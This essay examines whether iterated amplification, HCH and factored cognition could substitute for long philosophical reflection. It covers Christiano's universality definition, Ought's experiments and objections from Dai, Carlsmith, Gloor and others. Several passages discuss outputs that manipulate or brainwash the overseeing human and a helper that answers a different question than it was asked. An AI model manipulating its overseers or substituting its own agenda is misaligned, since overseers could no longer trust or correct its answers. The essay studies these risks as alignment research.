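# Amplification and Factored Cognition Applied to Philosophical Reasoning

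## What amplification, HCH and factored cognition are

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that no person can answer or judge well alone. A person splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. A new assistant then learns to give the combined answers directly, and the person uses copies of it to help with harder questions. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), developed the idea in the mid-2010s and published a first test of it with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018.

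HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised person who answers questions while able to consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Factored cognition means doing a complex mental task by dividing it into small, mostly independent tasks, each done without knowledge of the whole. The people behind these ideas had in mind questions whose right answers nobody can look up, and philosophy has many of these. The question is whether amplification could reach the conclusions a careful person would reach after years of reflection, or whether dividing the task destroys something that reflection needs.

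### The training loop

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a picture. But nobody can reliably judge a design for a city's transit system by looking at it, and waiting to see how the system turns out delays new data by ten years.

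The proposal replaces the missing training signal with answers from a group made up of a person, H, and copies of a model, X. H receives a question Q, asks X a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes an answer to Q. H and the copies of X together form the system $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and letting H work in this way is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X learns to predict the group's answer from Q alone. The improved X then replaces the old copies, and the cycle starts again.

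One of the tasks in their paper, restated here with cards, shows two rounds of this. There are 64 cards and a fixed way of shuffling them. A table lists where one shuffle moves the card in each position, and H may look up one entry at a time. In round one, H gets questions about two shuffles, such as where the card in position 5 ends up. The model is still untrained and its replies are useless, so H ignores them and uses the table. It shows that 5 goes to 19 and 19 goes to 32, so H answers 32. After many such questions, the model learns to give two-shuffle answers in one step.

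In round two the questions are about four shuffles. H asks the new model where two shuffles take position 5, and gets 32. H then asks where two shuffles take position 32, and gets 50, which answers the original question without H following any shuffle. The model is then trained to answer four-shuffle questions directly, so H can use it to answer eight-shuffle questions in the next round. After n rounds the model can handle 2ⁿ shuffles, though for each question H only asks the model two simpler ones and passes on the second answer.

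The helper's mistakes also affect H's answers. If the helper is right 99 times in 100 and H needs two answers from it, H will be right about 98 times in 100, assuming the errors are independent. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs, where the group's accuracy at each depth was a little below the model's accuracy one level down.

The loop does not need the group to be efficient, since the group's answers are worth learning from even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one copy alone. But H does need to know how to combine the pieces, and for the transit system that takes more than looking things up. H can ask about each design's cost, its risks and its usefulness to different groups of passengers, but then has to decide how much usefulness is worth how much money. There is no standard for a good answer outside the way H combines the parts, and X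 is supposed to learn H's values along with the skill.

### HCH

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in January 2016, begins with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives to each question exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine to consult. The definition refers to itself. With H(Q, M) for what Hugh says to question Q after consulting machine M, it reads

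$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \mathrm{HCH}).$$

Richard Kennaway, commenting under the post, asked how this ever ends, since if Hugh responds by asking the machine, the Hugh inside the machine will do the same. It ends only if Hugh goes about it sensibly, and another commenter, Vaniver, described how Hugh might do so with a mathematical conjecture. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy who gets A sees that he would need Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who gets Aa sees a proof and writes it down. Each copy returns a proof, a disproof or an admission of failure to the Hugh who asked, who uses what he can of it in his own answer.

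Each Hugh in such a tree is a node, meaning one person or model call with its own question, time limit and helpers. A node's context is all the information available to it during its task. The copy proving Aa has the statement of Aa in his context, but he doesn't know about the conjecture unless the copy above him mentioned it.

If the questions do not get smaller at each step, the equation can have more than one solution. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any reply satisfies it. A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse case, an answer that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH is then not uniquely defined and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Philosophical questions seem more vulnerable to this problem than lemmas. For example, what we owe to future people may depend on which moral intuitions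 deserve trust, which may depend partly on what those intuitions imply about future people. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down a record of the questions already asked above him. A copy could then notice that he was going in a circle, though the record would not show him where to break it.

Christiano was asked how capable a finite version would be, with a tree of ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and can put ten queries to the next level. He guessed that it would be roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other references to large documents. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. A full tree of that size would take about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years, so nobody will check the guess directly.

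The discussion so far concerns what people now call weak HCH, in which each copy answers one question and is then discarded. In strong HCH, a person can ask the same copy further questions and refer one copy to another. These rules make it much easier to see how knowledge could build up, but they also make the idea less clear, since Hugh could give the whole problem to one copy and keep talking to him for a year without dividing it. Evidence about short, separate tasks therefore applies mainly to weak HCH.

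*Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how to interpret the concept, places HCH halfway between a philosophical ideal and a concrete training scheme. HCH describes the answerer one would like to have, with enough structure to suggest how to approximate it, but is not itself a training method. Christiano proposed it as the best available specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", a claim that needs a separate argument.

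### Factored cognition

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, opens with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time for many questions, but not for one about a branch of physics you have never heard of. In the next step, you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each as able and motivated as you are and with fifteen minutes of their own, and you see their answers immediately. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies too. With two layers of copies, the tree holds 10,101 people and some 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work. A third layer brings the total to more than a century, though no one in the tree works for more than fifteen minutes.

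The factored cognition hypothesis is that everyone's time in such a tree adds up, so that the tree can do what one able person does in months or years, and perhaps a good deal more. People who pass small pieces of paper around according to instructions can carry out any algorithm, such as long multiplication, so raw computing power is not the difficulty. It is less clear whether people with fifteen minutes each could find the right procedure, which a single person would find by slowly getting used to a subject.

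Ought insisted that sub-tasks make sense without the wider context mainly because it wanted to train machine-learning systems on thinking, and hours of silent thought produce no training data. A short task with a written question and a written reply does produce a record. If the person knew nothing else about the project, that record contains nearly all the task-specific information they had, so a model that sees the same context has a fair chance of learning to do the same thing. If the person works on the project for a month, their replies will start to draw on memories that aren't in the data.

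Ought's later page of the same name, in a tutorial for programmers, adds a reason related to oversight. Developers can supervise a system by its final results or by its steps, but they can supervise the steps only if these are explicit and people can understand them. Philosophical questions hardly ever have a final result that can be checked, so developers would have to rely mostly on supervising the steps.

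The tasks are only mostly independent, however. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Whoever takes the question about interaction needs the other answers first, and can use only what they contain. The same account states two assumptions: that a person can break any piece of the task into clear smaller ones, and that a person can do the smallest pieces unaided, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. It is not obvious what the smallest pieces would be in philosophy. One might be a verdict on a single imagined case, or a judgment on whether one sentence follows from another.

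### Producing, checking and imitating

People who argue about whether amplification works often conflate three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that a tree of small tasks can produce good answers. The second is that such a tree can check answers, wherever they came from. This is called factored evaluation when the answer comes with an argument and different people each judge one step of it without seeing the rest. The third claim is about distillation, and holds that a trained model will match the tree.

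People may be able to check reasoning they couldn't produce, since many who could never find a proof can follow one line by line. Checking works completely in the card trick. If someone claims that position 5 leads to 50 and writes out the four moves, four strangers can check one move each, and the claim holds if all four moves are in the table and each starts where the last one ended. It's unclear whether an argument about free will can be checked this way. Distillation can succeed perfectly even if the tree reasons badly, and the developers then have a model that produces bad answers quickly.

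The 2018 experiments provide evidence almost entirely about distillation. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic tasks, including repeated shuffles and shortest paths through a network of 64 points, and compared their method with ordinary training on the correct answers. The amplified model learned nearly as quickly but used roughly twice the computation per question. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called a hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task to decompose questions. The program stood in for a person and split every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

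Developers discard the tree after training, and even a faithfully distilled model may reach the same answers by a quite different route. This matters more in philosophy than with cards, because someone who asks whether insects can suffer usually wants the reasons as much as the verdict. Christiano also had doubts about imitation. A version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm can be no more capable than the algorithm, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

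For philosophical reflection, though, distillation is less important, because a perfect copy of the tree is of little use if the tree can neither find good philosophical answers nor recognise them.

### Why philosophy is the hard case

Ought described its focus as training systems to answer questions where empirical feedback is difficult or impossible to get. Philosophy is at the impossible end of that range. For example, no later event will settle whether a person survives the gradual replacement of every cell in their brain, and there is no answer key for checking a proposed solution.

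Philosophers do not agree on a method either, for example on how far a strong intuition about one case should count against an otherwise attractive principle. *Epistemology of HCH* quotes the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who does not claim to have a fully general solution to metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy works and what would count as doing it well). She suggests proceeding roughly as scientists do, by preferring simple theories that fit our intuitions where those seem reliable and testing the theories on new cases. This is sensible, but the situations where she counts intuition as reliable include those that have already received a lot of analysis and reflection, so her approach partly depends on the long reflection that amplification was supposed to supply.

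Developers also can't simply train a model on examples of long reflection, because they have samples of people thinking for ten minutes but few of people thinking for ten years.

Amplification is attractive for philosophy because it does not require known correct answers. Without them, though, nothing outside the process would reveal a bad way of combining the parts. With the cards, the researchers could compare the model's answers with the truth, so a faulty rule would have immediately lowered the score. In a philosophical tree, a person who gives too much weight to vivid examples would do so at every node, and there would be no score to expose the error. Experimenters have therefore tested decomposition on tasks where they can check the answers. Ought, for example, used programming puzzles and claims about film reviews. How far their results apply to philosophy depends on whether philosophical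 thinking can be split up in the same ways.

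## The argument that many short deliberations can equal one long reflection

Nobody reflects on a question for ten years without a break. A philosopher who spends that long on free will thinks about it for an hour or an afternoon, goes off to teach or to sleep, and comes back to some notes and an imperfect memory of where things stood. If the notes were good enough, someone else with the same abilities could carry on from them. The case for HCH as a substitute for long reflection starts from this observation. It has four premises:

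1. A long reflection consists of short episodes of thinking, linked by memory and notes.
2. Copies of the person can perform those episodes in a tree, where written questions and answers take the place of memory and notes.
3. The person can answer the simplest questions well without help.
4. The person can answer any harder question well in a short time, given good answers to whatever simpler questions they choose to ask.

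The conclusion, reached by induction, is that the person at the root of a deep enough tree answers hard questions well. The people at the bottom get the simplest questions and answer them well. The people one level up therefore have good helpers, so they answer well too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

The logic is fine, but the argument depends mostly on the claim that good helpers are enough. Hugh has to think of the right questions, understand the replies and weigh them against each other, all in an hour, for every question that comes up anywhere in the tree. He can obviously do this for long multiplication, but whether he can do it for philosophy is more or less what we wanted to find out.

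Calling the questions "simpler" also assumes that they can be ordered by simplicity. Richard Kennaway, in the comments under Christiano's post, concluded that Hugh must only ask the machine questions that are smaller than his own "in some well-ordered sense", which rules out endless chains of ever smaller questions. Nobody has such an ordering for philosophical questions. Kennaway also complained that the method only gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. If "unaided" means that Hugh has ten years to himself, this is exactly what the argument is meant to show is possible, and it would be a remarkable result.

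Another difficulty is that the premises treat every answer as either good or bad. Suppose each person gets one answer in a hundred wrong, and any error spoils the result. A tree of 781 people would then get the right answer about four times in 10,000. But if a person with five helpers can still answer correctly when one reply is bad, perhaps because it conflicts with the other four, the error rate stays at about 1.1 in 100 however deep the tree is, provided the errors are independent. So the induction can still hold despite ordinary carelessness. It is much less clear that it can hold if Hugh has a blind spot, because all five of his helpers would share it.

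### Would a perfect copy of me be me?

Suppose Hugh gets this question, with an hour and five helpers. He first asks one helper, "How should I go about deciding whether a perfect copy of me would be me?" This helper, himself a copy of Hugh, also has an hour and five helpers. He replies that "be me" conflates whether the perfect copy would be the same person as Hugh with whether Hugh would have reason to care about the perfect copy's future as he cares about his own. He advises Hugh to ask these questions separately, and to start with a case in which the original survives.

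Hugh then gives a second helper a test case in which a machine scans a man, leaves him unharmed and builds an exact copy of him in the next room. He asks whether the copy is the man who was scanned. The helper doesn't need to know why Hugh is asking. He asks his own helpers whether two different people can both be the same person as a third, and they say no, because the two would then have to be the same person as each other. He tells Hugh that the copy is somebody else, because there are now two people and the original man never left the first room.

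Hugh is inclined to conclude that a copy is never the same person as the original, so he asks a third helper for the best objection. The helper replies that the argument works only when both people exist. If the machine destroys the original, only one candidate is left, and counting people no longer settles the question. One could say that the copy is the same person in that case. But then whether the copy is the same person depends on what happened to somebody in another room, which is hard to accept.

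Hugh's fourth question is whether he would have reason to care about such a copy's future as he cares about his own. The helper says that he mostly would, since the copy would love the same people and carry on the same plans, but admits that the thought of being destroyed still frightens him. Hugh's last question asks how much this fear should count. The answer is that it should count for little, because people would feel it whichever view were true.

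Hugh combines the replies and writes that the copy would not be the same person if the original survived, but that the case where the original is destroyed is unclear. He adds that the copy would preserve most of what he cares about in surviving, so whether the word "me" applies matters less than he thought.

This is a respectable answer, and no one spent more than an hour on it. But the decisive step was to separate being the same person from being someone whose future matters to Hugh, and Hugh may well have read about that distinction somewhere. If nobody had yet found the distinction that matters for a question, some copy would have to find it within an hour, and the copies above him would have to recognize its importance. The replies also didn't tell Hugh how to weigh a frightening thought against an argument, and when he asked, another copy had to weigh them by his own judgment.

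The amount of thinking in such a tree grows quickly. If every node has five helpers and one hour, a tree with d levels below the root takes

$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^d = \frac{5^{d+1} - 1}{4}$$

hours. Four levels below the root make 781 hours, or about twenty working weeks. Six levels make 19,531 hours, which is about ten working years. Hugh himself still experiences only one hour, because, as a commenter called Rafael Harth pointed out under Christiano's post, the scheme freezes time for each person while their helpers work.

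But those ten years differ from ten years of one person's reflection. The people at the bottom of the tree, who have no helpers and get the smallest questions, work four-fifths of the hours. Only 31 of the 19,531 hours go to the top three levels, and only one goes to the whole question, which a philosopher with ten years could return to every week. The tree also repeats some work. The commenter Vaniver noted that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, and copies of Hugh all over this tree would be working out what "same" means. Comparing their answers might expose mistakes, but the copies never meet, so they can't do this themselves.

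### HCH as a person's enlightened judgment

Christiano claimed that HCH is the best available specification of a person's "enlightened judgment," though he granted that it has plenty of problems. The idea goes back to his earlier definition of his considered judgment, which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes. In that definition, he spends a few days on a question with all the normal tools, including experiments and conversation, plus an oracle that can tell him his considered judgment about any other question. That judgment is whatever he would have concluded by the same process.

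A person can reflect much more in a few days with conversation than in an hour with written replies from copies of themselves. Harth observed that HCH is a family of schemes, with a different member for each choice of person and time limit. The claim about enlightened judgment is easier to believe when the person has days, but the claim that a tree of small tasks can replace long reflection is more useful to developers when the person has minutes. Evidence for one scheme may therefore not apply to another.

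The claim would also be empty if "enlightened" just meant "whatever HCH answers". *Epistemology of HCH* mentions two intuitions that an account of enlightened judgment should fit. Such a judgment should draw on many perspectives, and it shouldn't change unless the person gets new information. HCH seems well suited to drawing on many perspectives, since Hugh can ask for them one at a time. Stability is more doubtful, because an extra level of helpers may change Hugh's answer even though it gives him more thinking and no new facts about the world.

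The same essay compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. This definition lists the desirable properties but gives no procedure for achieving them. HCH does specify a procedure, but someone still has to show that it has those properties.

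Christiano himself doubted that a version of HCH built on prediction would be as capable as the algorithm behind it, but he thought max-HCH probably could be. In max-HCH, an algorithm searches for the answer that Hugh would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH. Christiano was also unsure whether these systems would continue to reflect Hugh's judgment, and hoped they would only if Hugh was "suitably prudent and wise".

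The more guarded Hugh is about what he reads and believes, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is both capable and faithful to their interests. The choice seems especially awkward in philosophy, since a long, unsettling argument for a conclusion Hugh dislikes could be manipulation or excellent philosophy. If he refuses to look at such arguments, he avoids the manipulation but also misses the chance to correct his mistakes.

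Wisdom may also cause problems. *Epistemology of HCH* describes an argument by Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, that a judge who cares about doing the most good has a reason to reward the most valuable information offered, whether or not it answers the question. Likewise, an altruistic Hugh who receives a narrow question about copying machines might use his reply for something more important. That could be admirable, but the copy who asked wouldn't get his answer, and the induction assumes that he does.

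### Universality and epistemic dominance

Christiano later looked for a more exact property than "answers well". In *Towards formalizing universality* he asks whether a question-answering system can be better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. The system's beliefs are the answers it gives, but any other computation's beliefs have to be inferred from its behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can work out from its moves which positions it must treat as strong. Christiano wants the system's answers to be better informed than any set of beliefs one could reasonably infer in this way.

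To compare beliefs, he brings in an onlooker with expectations 𝔼. Let 𝔼¹ be the beliefs of the question-answering system and 𝔼² those inferred from the other computation. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², from the onlooker's point of view, if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. This means that the onlooker goes by 𝔼¹ even after learning about 𝔼². Let X be 1 if some argument about copying contains a contradiction and 0 if it doesn't. The question-answering system puts the chance of a contradiction at 0.7 and the other computation implies 0.2. An onlooker who knows both numbers still expects 0.7, because the system has already taken into account whatever the other computation had to offer.

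The system epistemically dominates the computation if this holds for every reasonable way of inferring the computation's beliefs. No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated one, so Christiano lets the system's budget grow with the computation's. A family of systems is universal if, for every computation, some member of the family dominates it. He wants the increase in budget to be small. In a reply to a comment, he gave the example that max-HCH with a budget of kn should dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. In the tree with five helpers, adding a fifth level below the root raises the total from 781 hours to 3,906, so if k were 5, about one extra level would be enough.

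If this were true, it would help a lot with iterated amplification, because the group overseeing a model in each round could have all the information the model had, with modest extra computation. It would also give some protection against bad arguments. Christiano considers a computation that exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as treating two importantly different quantities as equal. A universal overseer would know about the flaw, and if it went on reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so. In the copying example, an argument might move from "exactly like me" to "me". A universal overseer would know about that step and could decide whether to accept it.

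But Christiano defined universality without showing that anything has it. He didn't expect his candidates to be universal if the people in them could receive arbitrarily complex inputs, because such inputs are likely to make people behave badly. So he would restrict what each person sees. The restriction also removes any knowledge that a person can use only when they see a lot at once, so the restricted tree may not be universal from the viewpoint of an unrestricted Hugh.

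Christiano's sketch of how HCH could catch up with unfamiliar reasoning carries over poorly to philosophy. When a method has predicted known answers well, HCH can infer that its assumptions are probably true and work out what follows from them. Philosophy has no stock of known answers to test a method against. *Towards formalizing universality* also covers a case that looks more promising, where one process designs a new way of reasoning and has reasons to expect it to work. HCH could learn those reasons. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and more worried about opaque methods that "just work". Much of a philosopher's intuition looks opaque. Hugh may feel sure that a verdict about some case is wrong but be unable to explain why, and the other copies have no record of how often his past verdicts were right to help them decide how far to trust him.

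Another weakness of the definition is that it depends on the observer, because a universal system must know any fact the observer knows. Christiano hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, and remarked that philosophers had thought about very similar problems at length without making the progress he needed. A full account of when to trust HCH on philosophical questions may therefore require first answering a philosophical question about justified belief.

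### Using philosophers without understanding philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, had worried about this kind of dependence before Christiano proposed HCH. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, he described three ways the builders of a very powerful AI could handle unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve all the problems beforehand and program in the solutions, but that would require foreseeing every philosophical problem the AI might meet. They could have the AI use the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without anyone understanding what "doing philosophy" is. Or they could come to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, which Dai called the white-box approach.

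HCH takes the black-box approach, since its definition includes Hugh without specifying how he thinks. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to finish the theory of philosophy before starting. Dai objected that it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. His objection was partly directed at indirect normativity, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. He thought that proposal would need superhuman power before it could solve any philosophical problems, so it couldn't be tested safely. Iterated amplification does better on this point because developers can stop after any round and look at the answers, though they would still need a way to tell whether the philosophical answers were good.

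A commenter replied to Dai that the box is made of humans, so one could test it in the usual way. This is a fair reply if the people inside live and work more or less normally. But HCH leaves each hour of Hugh's thinking intact and changes how the hours are connected. Human philosophy may work because of something that happens within an hour, such as noticing a contradiction, or across many hours, such as gradually losing interest in a bad question. Unless we know why human philosophy works, we can't tell whether it would still work when split up this way.

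Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) contains a rough model that makes the worry more specific. A philosopher proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates them, and updates some hidden state that changes how he will propose and evaluate in future. Dai meant this as a warning about machine learning, because a system trained on philosophers' visible output cannot observe the hidden state. HCH in its ideal form avoids part of the problem, since a real Hugh does the proposing and evaluating. But each copy of Hugh exists only until he answers, so any change in his hidden state is lost except for what he wrote down.

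The same essay compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output and never signals that it has finished, so nobody can be sure it has settled on the right answer, even if it has. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of debate is enough for all philosophical problems. A tree with a set number of levels always stops, but its answer doesn't show whether another level would have reversed it. If the 781-hour tree and the 19,531-hour tree gave the same answer, that would be mildly reassuring, though both would contain the same Hugh with the same habits.

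Dai discussed something like this comparison in the comments, where another commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against protected human reasoning, for which HCH was a candidate. Dai thought this much riskier than the alternatives, because all the models might fail on a class of problems nobody knew existed. He would prefer to put the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe, productive environment, where they could delegate work to other reasoning processes but would face no time pressure to do so. They could use something like HCH, but only after satisfying themselves that it worked. The issue is still open, and when Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai in 2026 for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, they discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with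 crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Several solutions to one definition

The equation that defines HCH can have other bad solutions besides the answer that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it gave a subtler example, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that a proof of this can't be communicated. Every Hugh hears this from a source he trusts and passes it on. None of them ever sees a reason to believe it, but they all think that's because the proof can't be communicated.

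A finite tree avoids this multiplicity. The people at the bottom answer alone, the people above them consult those answers, and so on, so there is only one result for a given Hugh and a given number of levels. The induction also uses a finite tree, so the objection doesn't directly apply to it. The objection does apply to the infinite ideal, and it may apply to training, where a model learns from answers that people gave with the help of an earlier model. If an unsupported conviction gets into the model at some stage, the people using it may confirm it in every later round. Hugh could refuse to accept anything without a reason, but that would be a drastic rule in philosophy, where much rests on intuitions that people can't justify further.

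Finite trees can also each give a definite answer without those answers converging as the trees get deeper. Suppose Hugh always finds his helper's objection convincing and gives the opposite verdict. A one-level tree then gives yes, a two-level tree gives no, and a three-level tree gives yes again. Philosophical exchanges of replies and counter-replies may follow the same pattern.

The definition of HCH also doesn't ensure that its answers to different questions are consistent. *Epistemology of HCH* reports that Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, compared HCH with logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Logical induction has guarantees of rationality that there is no reason to expect of HCH by default. Demski wondered whether HCH could get similar guarantees if one assumed that human deliberation eventually notices and repairs inconsistencies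 a computer could efficiently find. That assumption is plausible for one person who keeps thinking, but in a tree, the inconsistent answers may belong to two copies who never compare them.

### Several outcomes of one reflection

The argument so far assumes that there is such a thing as the conclusion Hugh would reach after long reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*, where he criticises the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith points out that humans have no internal slot from which their values could be read. On the view he criticises, their values are whatever the idealisation produces, so one can't choose the right procedure by checking that it leaves their values unchanged.

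He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealised self read it? You might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards you would say that it had shown you something important. Suppose one of Hugh's helpers reads the novel and reports that egoism is correct. If Hugh asks another copy to check, that copy will either read the novel and agree, or not read it and be less well informed. Hugh can't settle the matter by being prudent, because he would already need to know whether the novel was a danger or an insight.

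Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure by the person's actual attitudes, by their idealised attitudes, or without reference to their attitudes, and finds problems with each. HCH mixes actual and idealised attitudes. When Hugh asked his first helper how to approach the question of the copy, he was letting his helpers choose the procedure they would follow. That helper could ask his own helpers the same thing, but at the bottom of the tree somebody has to rely on the attitudes Hugh has now.

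Lukas Gloor reaches a related conclusion in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He describes a reflection procedure as an environment (the options a person has) plus a strategy for using them, and mentions HCH as one of the more rigorously specified procedures. If small changes in the set-up, or different runs of the same procedure, led a person to confidently adopt very different values, their idealised values are under-defined. Gloor thinks this is likely to some degree, partly because the order in which people meet considerations can affect their conclusions. Hugh might have written a different answer if his first helper had sent back the frightening thought of being destroyed, and the distinction between identity and concern had come later or not at all.

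Gloor stresses that setting up the reflection also takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether the person reflects alone, whom they may talk to and how much they may change along the way. With HCH, someone has to choose Hugh, the time limit and the number of helpers, and tell Hugh how guarded to be. Gloor asks why people who trust themselves to make such choices before reflecting shouldn't trust themselves to form some moral convictions equally early. He also worries that years alone in a reflection environment could cause loneliness and boredom that distort the result. HCH has an advantage here, since no copy spends more than an hour reflecting.

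Carlsmith and Gloor are writing about values, and on the views they discuss there is no independent truth for reflection to discover. Their criticism has much less force for a question like whether two people can both be identical to a third, which logic settles however Hugh reasons about it. It has more force for the question of whether Hugh should care about his copy's future as he cares about his own.

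Dependence on the order of experiences counts against ordinary reflection as much as against HCH. If Hugh could live through the same ten years several times, with books and conversations in a different order, he might reach several conclusions, and it would be unfair to require the tree's answers to match all of them. A fairer standard is whether the tree's answers differ from those of a long reflection by more than long reflections differ from each other. Nobody knows how much long reflections differ, because nobody has been able to repeat the same ten years and compare the results.

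## The objection that philosophical insight cannot be assembled from short tasks

The induction for HCH relies on Hugh working out, within his hour, which questions to ask and how to interpret the replies. But some people have reached important results apparently without asking themselves any questions. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and credited his ability to his family's goddess.

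*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, an online post from early 2019, questions whether HCH could be universal, in Christiano's sense of knowing whatever the computations it oversees know. If an AI proved theorems by reasoning as Ramanujan did, a universal HCH would have to be at least as well informed as that AI. The post's author agreed that explicit verbal steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's theorems, since other mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, but saw no reason to think that such steps could have generated the theorems, and knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in the same style.

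Philosophy has the same gap between finding and checking. Suppose Hugh has to say whether knowing something just means having a true belief and good reasons for it. A woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She correctly believes that it is three o'clock and has a good reason to, but she doesn't know the time. Anyone can follow this counterexample in a minute. Finding it is harder, because the questions "What is a belief?" and "What is a good reason?" don't obviously lead to stopped clocks.

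### Flashes and practice

In one story about Ramanujan, the puzzle is to find n and x for a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a number written as nested fractions) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

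A commenter under the post thought that the flashes of insight in such stories were exaggerated. An experienced mathematician could see within a minute roughly where this puzzle leads. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which one can rewrite as

$$(2n+1)^2 - 2(2x)^2 = 1.$$

This is a case of Pell's equation, which every number theorist knows how to solve with continued fractions. Here the continued fraction for √2 yields 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on, where the numerator is 2n + 1 and the denominator is 2x. Only 577/408 fits a street of the right length, so n is 288 and x is 204. Ramanujan worked extensively on continued fractions, so he had every reason to think of them.

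The same commenter brought up the taxi numbered 1729. When a visitor called the number dull, Ramanujan famously replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes the reply was not a flash of insight, because Ramanujan had written the fact down years before.

This reply partly explains Ramanujan's insight, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to HCH. According to the commenter, people who spend hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics start to see such connections quickly, but a node has only an hour. A tree of people who know no number theory could still solve the puzzle by dividing up the 451 possible street lengths and testing each one, but they would get 288 and 204 without finding the continued fraction or understanding why it works.

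The difficulty mostly goes away if the person in the tree has already had the practice. If Hugh is a philosopher who has worked on personal identity for twenty years and senses within seconds where an argument about copying goes wrong, every copy of him can do the same. The objection therefore applies mainly to questions for which nobody has yet developed the right intuitions, so the tree would have to develop them itself. Many of the philosophical questions people would most like to give such a system are probably of this kind.

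Another comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* is about how much thinking HCH would need to match the imagined theorem-prover. HCH would presumably have to work out how the theorem-prover reasons and then reason the same way. The commenter saw no reason why this should take only k times the original amount of thinking, as Christiano assumed, since HCH might have to understand an opaque program and invent new theory to explain its success. If k is 5, matching 10,000 hours of thought takes 50,000 hours. If the time instead grows with the square of the original, it takes 100 million hours, and the commenter thought it might grow faster than any fixed power.

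A third commenter suggested that HCH could label any computation it can't understand within the budget as problematic. This may be sensible for overseeing an AI, but in philosophy it would mean setting aside every intuition nobody can yet explain.

### Asking and solving in turn

Rafael Harth ended a series of essays on factored cognition by asking why a tree might fail where a long reflection succeeds. He compared the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. Harth thought that both divide the problem into pieces, since ordinary thinking also consists largely of posing smaller questions. For example, someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head will probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and add the results, and someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are and what she has complained about lately.

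Hugh does not have to plan all his questions in advance, because he can read each reply before asking the next. Harth found two differences between Hugh and a solitary thinker that matter. The alternating problem is that Hugh can switch between asking and solving only a limited number of times before his hour is up, while the solitary thinker can do so millions of times. The translation problem is that anything one node learns has to pass through text to reach another.

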